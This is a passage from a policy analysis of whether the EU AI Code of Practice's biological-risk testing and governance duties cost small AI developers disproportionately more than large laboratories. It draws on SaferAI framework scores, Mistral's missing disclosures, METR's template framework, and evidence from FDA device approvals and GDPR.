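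Suppose that developers usually give a model 20 attempts at each task in an agent test, and that the test costs $40,000 at the prices used earlier. A leading laboratory then publishes a finding that 100 attempts reveal abilities that 20 miss. A signatory that keeps to 20 attempts now has to explain why its elicitation is still good enough. If it can't, it has to run 100 attempts, and its test costs $200,000. The extra $160,000 is 0.0016 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and a little under 1 percent of the yearly sales of the 60-person start-up.

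The laboratory paid for the research, and the start-up gets it for free. But the laboratory chose what to research, and a company with plenty of computing power is likely to find improvements that use a lot of it. Economists describe a similar effect as raising rivals' costs, where a company can gain from an expense it also bears if its competitors find it harder to bear.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He said that Anthropic had already taken many of the steps he proposed and encouraged other leading companies to do the same. If they do, embedded evaluation could meet the glossary's definition of best practice even if the AI Office doesn't change the Code.

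Anthropic's contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of the $65 billion annual revenue rate that Kahn reports for the company. A 60-person firm would need to spend far less. Still, one full-time evaluator at €200,000 a year would cost 1 percent of the start-up's sales, roughly three times Anthropic's share.

### What slows the rise

The Code limits this process in several ways. One laboratory's new method isn't best practice until other providers accept it. The recitals also make the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk and excuse signatories from repeating assessments that are still appropriate. A start-up whose model is well behind the frontier could argue that it doesn't need a method developed for the most dangerous models. It can use a less advanced method if that conclusively rules out the risk.

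The recital on innovation, which favours more efficient methods that are at least as safe, could also make the standard cheaper to meet. Suppose the start-up suspects that 20 well-chosen tasks, with 100 attempts at each, reveal as much as all 100 tasks. The shorter test would cost $40,000 instead of $200,000. But the start-up has to run the full test at least once to prove this, so it saves nothing on its first model. A government institute could do the comparison once for everybody, which would be a good use of public money.

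The recital also encourages methods that block dangerous biology without blocking useful medical research. This could raise costs, since the recital acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort.

The Code's definition of the state of the art does not mention cost. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires companies to weigh the cost of implementation alongside the state of the art when they choose security measures. A small signatory to the Code has to raise cost concerns indirectly, through proportionality or the recital on smaller firms. It must also be ready to show the AI Office why it relied on a particular practice, whether standard or innovative.

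The definition could also lower the baseline. If the leading companies all became less careful, the practice they accept as best could become less demanding. The state of the art would be harder to lower because it includes research outside the companies. For biological risk, a slow weakening of the largest laboratories' practices is at least as worrying as a rise in standards that small firms can't afford.

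### Do the laboratories meet the standard themselves?

The Code seems to require more than large laboratories already do. When the chapter appeared, CSET thought it went far beyond industry practice. The best available scores also suggest that large laboratories fall short of the Code, though the scores were not designed to test compliance with it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the published frameworks of 12 AI companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 judgements came with a supporting quotation from the framework and a suggestion for improvement.

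Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best commitment that any of the 12 had made for each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every company's best commitments combined | Comparable demand in the EU Code |
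|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | Open-ended testing for abilities nobody predicted |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | Measurable risk tiers with a safety margin |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | Safeguards that withstand attack |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% | Named people responsible for risk, and internal audit in larger firms |

The last column is only a rough match, because a low score against aviation's standards doesn't prove a breach of the Code. Some individual findings match more closely. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, whereas the Code requires open-ended testing. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of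 the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

The Code's governance measures for large companies appear to include things that most of them had not publicly promised. The measures for small companies are lighter and don't require an internal audit function or a separate risk committee. The claim that the Code copies the largest laboratories' practices is therefore weak on governance.

The case that the baseline is built around the largest laboratories is stronger for biological testing. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks concentrate on familiar categories of risk, including biological weapons, and the Code makes the same category compulsory. The leading laboratories already used the methods the Code lists, such as question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies. A small firm that had never tested for biological misuse would have to adopt methods that Anthropic or OpenAI had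 already paid to develop.

The study measured what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and it focused more on whether a commitment existed than on whether it was good. The scoring also required subjective judgement. Companies may have revised their frameworks since December 2025, and those that signed the Code send the AI Office an unredacted version that outsiders don't see. The scores therefore show that large laboratories had documented much less than a demanding standard would require, but not how many would fail the Code.

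If the AI Office treated best practice as the best thing that any provider does on each point, it would hold every signatory to the combined score of 54 percent, which no company meets. That would be a practical problem for small firms. Anthropic would have to gain 20 points and Cohere 46. The glossary suggests a milder reading, because one company's unusual promise isn't generally accepted by providers.

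### Who shaped the text?

Independent experts wrote the Code, not laboratory employees. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies large and small, academics, safety specialists, copyright holders and campaign groups. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) had already invited model providers, companies that build products on other firms' models, and independent experts, among others.

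Model providers had more access to the drafting of the Code than other participants. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced a meeting on 23 October 2024 between providers and the experts chairing the work, on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to providers. Small providers could presumably attend such workshops too, but a start-up that only used other companies' models would have had to rely on the wider consultation.

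Giulia Torchio and Samuel Goodger followed the process for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Their paper, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), cites a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to Commission meetings and had its own workshops. Experts from the working groups told them that the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft. They acknowledge help from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong AI safety rules, so their sympathies probably lie with the critics of industry. Even so, they judge the final Code an acceptable compromise and praise the Commission for managing most of the process well.

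The biggest changes between drafts concerned which risks a company had to consider:

- The first draft listed six systemic risks.
- The second separated compulsory risks from "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to infrastructure and fundamental rights.
- The third renamed the optional group with a longer phrase that made it sound more optional still. In its introduction, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the changes mainly as streamlining, clarification and simplification.
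- The final text, from July 2025, abandoned the two groups. It has four specified risks, and signatories must also analyse whether others, such as major accidents, are systemic.

Biological weapons stayed on the compulsory list throughout, so these arguments had little effect on the cost of testing for them.

Torchio and Goodger say the final text also dropped the third draft's protection for whistleblowers and its adequacy assessments for providers. The Code still mentions a policy against retaliation, but only as an example of a healthy risk culture, and signatories must still review whether their own Frameworks are adequate. On publication day, the chairs of the safety chapter recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, so they evidently thought the legal protection was too weak.

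Torchio and Goodger also say that the final version has no safeguards against systemic risk during a model's development. That seems too strong, since signatories must run light tests at chosen points in training.

External evaluation remained after the final round of drafting. It is one of the most expensive parts of a small firm's biological assessment, and Torchio and Goodger welcome it. If large companies influenced the last draft, they used that influence to remove duties they disliked. For a start-up, this would be a strange kind of capture, because the changes removed inexpensive duties for everyone but kept the costly tests.

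There is less evidence of small firms' influence. The Commission counts them among the contributors, and the recital on simplified compliance and the concessions on governance and reporting may reflect their requests. The chairs list providers, civil society and independent experts as sources of feedback. Those providers could include small companies, but the chairs were writing for 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models, so they had no strong reason to ask how a 60-person company would pay for a biological assessment.

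### The signatory taskforce

Discussion of the Code's meaning has moved to the Signatory Taskforce. Signatories can choose to join, and most have, according to Werner (2026) in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members can comment on guidance documents and request meetings. Other companies can still respond to formal public consultations, but a small developer that hasn't signed misses the earlier discussion, as does Meta, which also hasn't signed.

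The European Commission publishes the members' names in the taskforce's rules of procedure, which it calls a Vademecum. The Commission's list of signatories gives some idea of the balance between very large companies and others. Eight of the 22 companies listed, counting xAI, are very large. They would hold just over a third of the seats if every signatory joined, and two-thirds if only 12 joined, including all eight.

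The number of small members matters less than the subject under discussion. Pleias or Bria AI can contribute to a debate on copyright, but a company without a systemic-risk model has little to report about testing one for biological misuse. The AI Office will hear about such testing mostly from the largest members, and perhaps from Mistral AI.

The AI Office doesn't have to agree with them, and sometimes it hasn't. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. According to CADE, the AI Office told the taskforce to reserve such clauses for exceptional cases.

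### Do small firms pay more in proportion?

The claim about proportional cost has the best support because it follows from arithmetic that neither side disputes. The Code doesn't lower its testing standard for small companies, and The Future Society estimates that compliance takes a much smaller share of the investment in a larger model. Its figures are modelled because companies don't publish what they spend on compliance.

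Kahn, who disagrees with Sacks, accepts that large companies probably find rules easier to follow, but argues that competition can survive this. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and says the public is better off for having the rules. He adds that regulation isn't the main reason the car industry is concentrated.

The comparison with restaurants is imperfect because the Code was written with the makers of a few frontier models in mind, while food inspectors designed their rules for kitchens of every size. An inspection also costs a small café very little. Car manufacturing is a closer comparison, because a new manufacturer has to pay for crash tests before it sells anything.

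Kahn's point about the main cause of concentration is more persuasive. Amodei argues that AI concentrates economic power because powerful models need so much computing to train and run. For a start-up that has spent €27 million on staff and hardware for a model, compliance might add only 3 percent. Biological testing can make a weak position worse, but it is unlikely to be what keeps most small companies away from the frontier.

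The timing of the rules also favours established companies, apart from any effect of testing costs. Torchio and Goodger report that the AI Office offered signatories a one-year grace period for models released after 2 August 2025, along with leniency on fines. OpenAI and Google had models to release in that year, but a start-up that launches its first model in 2027 gets no grace period.

In the United States, the claim about proportional cost does not hold for most small developers. The state laws that Sacks blamed for damaging start-ups apply their heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His complaint would fit the EU Code better, whose duties can apply to a company with almost no sales.

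The revenue threshold does not fully reassure start-ups. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, notes that they contest Amodei's argument on this point. They have some grounds for doubt, because a legislature can lower the threshold, a growing company may cross it, and customers may ask suppliers of any size for the same tests.

### Did large laboratories seek the rules to burden rivals?

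Anthropic has asked for regulation, and it endorsed California's SB 53 before the bill passed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. His proposals, which Common Dreams summarises, include mandatory risk assessments, independent safety tests with government power to block a model, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Vice-President JD Vance has also noticed AI companies asking for regulation, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

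However, asking for rules is weak evidence that a company wants to burden start-ups. Amodei wrote on X in August 2026 that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies while "advantaging smaller competitors", and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's abilities. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported that he gave Sacks a similar reply in October 2025. SB 53 matches his description, whereas a company that wanted to use the law against start-ups would have asked for a lower threshold.

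Amodei also objected to an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, because he thought its precise tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. He preferred SB 53, which separates large companies from small ones. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, he explained that Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors "or even just be accused of" it.

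Amodei's reason for preferring flexible rules is sound, because models quickly outgrow biological tests. A sceptic could still point out that such rules suit a company that already has lawyers and biosecurity staff to decide what counts as adequate, while a small developer outside the exemption might prefer a precise test it could run.

Large AI developers have behaved quite differently from Anthropic, which makes a common plan hard to believe. The Decoder describes Anthropic as the only major AI company that openly backed SB 53, and cites reports that OpenAI tried to put legal pressure on the bill's supporters. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's latest proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

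Large companies also resisted the EU Code. Torchio and Goodger say that industry, especially foreign companies, strongly opposed strict measures on copyright and risk and repeatedly threatened not to sign. US government representatives also tried to influence the talks. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that Meta had announced its refusal by the time some 26 companies signed. If the Code protected every incumbent, Meta would have had good reason to welcome it.

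Meta's refusal doesn't rule out a baseline that favours other large laboratories, whose interests differ from Meta's. Meta has released many models as open weights, and developers of such models can't rely on account checks or monitoring to make a capable model acceptable. Rules that count these controls in a model's favour may help OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access online, against both Meta and small open-weight developers. The American Conservative raises this possibility, suggesting that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to the closed laboratories. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights while dealing with their specific risks.

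Nobody has produced a document or a witness showing that a large laboratory supported biological testing rules in order to raise small firms' costs. Sacks infers the motive from who would benefit. But Anthropic's most threatening competitors are OpenAI and Google, which can afford any test that Anthropic can. If Anthropic's proposals do have a commercial purpose, slowing those two would be a more plausible one than shutting out a company with 60 employees.

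## What does experience show about published guidance and small firms?

Europe has had an official method for assessing biological risk from AI only since July 2025, when the Commission published the Code of Practice, and there is little public evidence of how small developers use it. The evidence on medical devices is better, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved high-risk devices for decades and economists can measure how long each approval took. Studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, are more relevant to the critics' fear that a costly rule drives business towards the largest companies.

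### Mistral's missing document

Mistral AI is the most informative example among the Code's smaller signatories because it is the most likely to have a model with systemic risk. In 2024, before the Code existed, the company promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement between governments and AI companies made at a summit in Seoul.

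Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It records no public safety framework for Mistral and no mention of any biological or chemical test of its Mistral Large 3 model. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Mistral among six companies that had joined the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework. IBM, a large company that has signed the Code, had only summarised its existing governance practices.

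OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 shows what a large laboratory publishes. According to the index, the part on biological and chemical risk takes up eight pages. OpenAI tested the model on 350 virology troubleshooting questions that SecureBio keeps private and on 108 short-answer questions about laboratory procedures, which 19 people with PhDs had also answered. Another test had three questions on each of 52 procedures, and the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with PhDs was 36.4 percent. SecureBio and the US government's CAISI ran their own evaluations, and OpenAI offered rewards to outsiders who could get past the biological safeguards. If each of the 31 people with PhDs worked for one day at $1,500, the human comparison alone cost $46,500.

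| Company and model | Code's safety chapter | Pages on chemical and biological risk | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not signed | 19 | Knowledge questions, laboratory troubleshooting, agent tasks |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Signed | 11 | Red-teaming by nine biology and two chemistry experts, virology tasks, biological design tasks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Signed | 8 | Question sets with expert comparison, design tasks, outside evaluations |
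| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Signed | 2, shared with cybersecurity | Question sets |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Signed | None | None mentioned |

The page counts come from the index's references and are a crude measure, since a long report can describe weak tests. Still, the companies that signed the Code did not always publish more. Meta refused to sign and published the most pages, while xAI signed and covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in two pages. xAI is also far richer than Mistral, so money doesn't fully explain the differences in length.

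Mistral may have done more than it has published, since signatories report mainly to the AI Office. It told the news agency AFP that it complies with the AI Act (*Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*). It also argued that the index suits closed models and penalises open-weight ones, because companies that download a model decide how to deploy it and can build their own safety controls. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that Mistral had not even answered the institute's questionnaire.

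Mistral's argument holds for filters and account checks, which a developer can't operate on someone else's computers, but not for tests of ability. Whether a model has enough knowledge to help an attacker doesn't depend on which hospital or bank installs it. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also publish many open-weight models and ranked higher than Mistral overall, though all four got an F for risk assessment.

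Mistral opened a preview of its next model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and said that cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities were red-teaming a version with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities. Some of the partners may have tested biology too, but Mistral's description doesn't mention it. The company released the weights on 29 October, 17 business days after the preview opened. That is slightly less than the 20 business days that the Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations, though testing may well have begun earlier. Once the weights are out, "it's impossible to contain access", Mistral's Pierre Stock said in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*.

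Large 4 may not carry the full duties. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them at a time. By the rule of thumb used earlier for ESM3, it would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens of training, which is plausible but not certain for a model of this kind. If it crossed that threshold, the AI Office will have a Model Report that outsiders can't read.

Mistral's experience provides little evidence about cost, because its complaint to AFP concerned the fit of the criteria and it gave no figure for the cost of testing. But the case weakens the idea that a published method is enough to make a smaller developer's biological testing visible to customers, competitors or researchers.

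### A free framework and its gaps

METR has tried to lower the cost of the paperwork directly. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) follows the Code's safety chapter from start to finish, written as if by an imaginary developer. It covers risk identification, risk tiers, safeguards, standards for evaluations, monitoring after launch, Model Reports and the allocation of responsibility. METR released it into the public domain, so a start-up can edit it and use it as its own.

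The November 2025 version also draws on California's SB 53. A key shows whether each passage comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither. This saves a small firm a lot of legal reading, because the firm can see which sentences it could delete.

The biological part gives a working definition of a dangerous model, which NIST and the Code do not. In the August 2025 version, the tier begins when a model gives non-experts guidance that makes them significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR makes this measurable by comparing a model with existing ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each decided, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have reached an equivalent level. METR presumes that a model with similar scores on biological tests has also reached the tier, unless later evidence,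 such as a laboratory study with volunteers, indicates otherwise.

Applying this rule costs a start-up no more than a few question sets. But large laboratories set the baseline, since three companies' cautious decisions about their own products become the trigger for everyone else. Those products are models from 2025, and a start-up that keeps pace with the best open models has probably caught up with them. It could try to claim the exception by citing the inconclusive laboratory trial of 2025.

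Reaching the tier is expensive because the example framework then requires strong protection against theft of the weights, identity checks for users who want advanced biological help, monitoring, and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. The developer must also verify that red-teamers can't find a universal way past the safeguards in "thousands of hours" of work. At $1,500 for an eight-hour day, 2,000 hours would cost $375,000, roughly what The Future Society estimated for all the internal evaluations of a model at 10^24 FLOP. METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers or safeguards and that developers can choose others. A small firm without a biologist may copy them anyway because it can't defend an alternative.

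The framework also rules out releasing the weights of a model that reaches the tier. Mistral couldn't adopt that sentence without changing its business.

Other passages are blank or incomplete, with square brackets where the developer has to define a tier for harmful manipulation or justify when during training it will run light tests. One suggestion is to test at every doubling of effective compute. A start-up that begins counting at 10^24 FLOP and trains to 3 × 10^25 would pass four doublings and so run four rounds of tests, although the Code allows a less frequent schedule. A company whose model has already reached the biological tier must write a second, higher tier, and METR only sketches what that might contain.

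In the November version, METR writes that it does not believe the document is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that the document may not fully comply with the rules. The Code commits signatories to a state-of-the-art Framework, so a firm that copied the text unchanged would be submitting a document that METR itself considers inadequate. METR's *Published company policies* calls the drafts "illustrative only".

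No company appears to have said publicly that it built its framework on the example. That isn't strong evidence that companies haven't used it, because they don't have to credit public-domain text and may send their finished documents only to the AI Office. METR also offers a draft called "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", whose title fits most small developers better. One developer took a more expensive route. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from August 2025.

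A small firm that starts from free published text saves the cost of a first draft, but it also has to decide whether each later revision matters to it. METR has published three versions of its example since April 2025, the first based on a draft of the Code. Anthropic's policy, an obvious model for firms writing their own, has gone through five versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4.

### What small device makers report

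AI companies rarely disclose what they spend on compliance, so the closest accounts from small firms come from another industry. *Navigating Medical Device Certification* reports interviews with innovators, the notified bodies that certify devices for the European market, and others involved. Participants mostly accepted that certification was necessary. Many said that it disproportionately burdened small and medium-sized firms, which relied on scarce and expensive consultants because they lacked in-house knowledge and useful templates and examples. Notified bodies were short of capacity and seemed to find small firms less attractive as clients.

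Interviews can't measure how much any of this costs, and people who have struggled with a regulator may be more eager to talk about it. Still, the complaints closely match the position of the 60-person start-up. It would also compete with much larger clients for a few qualified evaluators, and a template would be most useful where it replaced a consultant.

A related paper on software that counts as a medical device, *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, found that lack of knowledge can keep firms, especially start-ups, off the market, and that acquiring the missing skills adds cost. It distinguishes two kinds of ignorance, which an earlier American study had tried to measure. A firm may not know how its product works in the body or how a regulator will understand it, or it may understand the product but not know what to put in the application.

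### Stern's study of device approvals

The best measurements come from the economist Ariel Dora Stern. Her 2017 paper, *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, used FDA approvals of medical devices from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first company to seek approval in each new category of device with the company that followed it. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in the approval process, which implies about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. She estimated that the delay cost pioneers at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

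Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, with pioneers getting through review faster. So the advantage of going second depends on how a regulator works.

Stern then looked for the reason and found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, which suggests that the FDA was not slow because new technology is hard to judge. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports that she examined guidance on nine devices, and that later applicants' approval times fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, once the FDA had published objective guidelines on what an application should contain and how it would be evaluated.

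This is the strongest evidence that published guidance can save firms a lot of time, but it has several weaknesses. It rests on only nine devices. The FDA chose when to write each guideline, probably once it understood the device, so its reviewers' growing experience may explain part of the gain. The figures also suggest that these devices weren't typical, because if 6.1 months was a 40 percent reduction, their reviews would otherwise have taken about 15 months, well below the average follower's 21. And Stern measured time under review, not total cost. If firms had to run three months of extra laboratory tests before applying to follow a guideline, a review six months shorter would save them only three months.

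Stern's evidence on small firms is less direct. She found that they were less likely than large firms to be pioneers in new device markets, as one would expect if firms with less money find the longer process harder to get through. She didn't show that guidelines brought more small firms into the market. That is a reasonable guess, but guidelines arrive after the pioneer has finished, so they can help only small firms willing to enter later.

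Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied a different change. The FDA sometimes loosens its requirements for an established type of device, and Rogers compared the affected types with others. After deregulation, companies produced more and better new technologies, with the largest increases among smaller firms and firms with less regulatory experience. More companies entered, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. The regulator's choice again weakens the evidence, because the FDA presumably loosens rules for devices it considers well understood, and those might have attracted new firms anyway.

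The guidelines Stern studied explained a requirement that stayed in place, while the reforms Rogers studied reduced the requirement itself. Only Rogers' study clearly shows small firms gaining the most. For AI, this favours risk-based exemptions, such as the Code's route for similarly safe or safer models, over a better explanation of the full assessment. It does not show that lighter biological tests would be safe.

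### Data protection and concentration

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and applies to organisations of every size that handle Europeans' personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent.

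Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Three suppliers with 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market score 3,800. If the largest grows to 58 percent and the smallest shrinks to 12, the score rises 16 percent, to 4,408. The change that Johnson and colleagues found was therefore noticeable but did not amount to a takeover of the market. It had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, the group regulators watched most closely.

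*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found a larger effect on small producers. From data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, it estimates that GDPR caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the arrival of new apps.

The GDPR applied to almost everyone at once, so neither study could compare affected European firms with similar unaffected ones, and other changes around the same date could account for some of the effect. Neither study isolates the effect of guidance either. Regulators had published guidelines on consent before the law took effect, and concentration rose anyway, but nobody knows whether it would have risen further without them.

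The mechanism in the website study matters more for AI than the percentage. Websites were the suppliers' customers, and they responded to legal risk by dropping the suppliers they trusted least to comply. A hospital choosing between Google's model and a start-up's might reason the same way about biological safety, however much the start-up had spent on testing. Guidance could help because a recognised assessment gives an unknown supplier evidence to show customers. But if only the largest companies can afford the assessment, the hospital has another reason to choose Google.

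### How far the comparisons carry over

| | High-risk devices in the US | GDPR | Biological testing under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the regulator checks | Before sale, while the firm waits | Mostly after a complaint or breach | The firm reports by launch and doesn't wait for approval |
| How long a published method lasts | Often years | Years | Years for procedure, sometimes months for test questions |
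| Danger in publishing it | Very little | Very little | Questions can leak into training data or help an attacker |
| Firms covered | Makers of certain devices | Almost every organisation | Developers of models with systemic risk |

Stern's six-month saving is in the time a firm waits for permission. The AI Office doesn't grant permission, so a European start-up has no such wait to shorten. Its delays come earlier, when it decides what to test and looks for evaluators. In the earlier example, finding evaluators and then testing took 40 business days and could cost €3 million in sales. If guidance cut that by the same 40 percent, the start-up would save 16 days and up to €1.2 million. But there is no evidence that the proportion would be the same, and clearer instructions alone wouldn't shorten the 20 days the Code describes for testing.

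Stern's distinction between novelty and procedure applies only partly to AI. A heart valve guideline can specify how long the valve must last in a testing machine, and designing a valve to pass that test makes it a better valve, but training a model to fail a set of biology questions may change little except its score. The FDA also knew roughly what counted as a good result, whereas biological testing of AI models still has no pass mark. Guidance on what to put in a Model Report should therefore work better than guidance on how much risk is acceptable.

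The GDPR is a poor guide to how many small firms are at risk. It covered millions of apps and websites, many with hardly any income, while the safety chapter's drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers. The GDPR's lesson about customers applies better, particularly to small developers that no AI law covers.

The follower's advantage may be the most encouraging result for small AI developers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI usually reach each new level of ability first, so they have to work out with the AI Office what an adequate biological assessment looks like. A start-up that arrives a year later deals with officials who have read several Model Reports, even if the AI Office publishes nothing. Device makers also benefited from public guidelines, in which the FDA set out what it had learnt. The AI Office can publish similar guidelines on procedure, but the Model Reports themselves are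 confidential.

By contrast, a company like EvolutionaryScale would be the first in its category if the Commission designated its protein model, and officials would have no earlier assessment to draw on. The company would have to pay the costs of going first from a small firm's budget.
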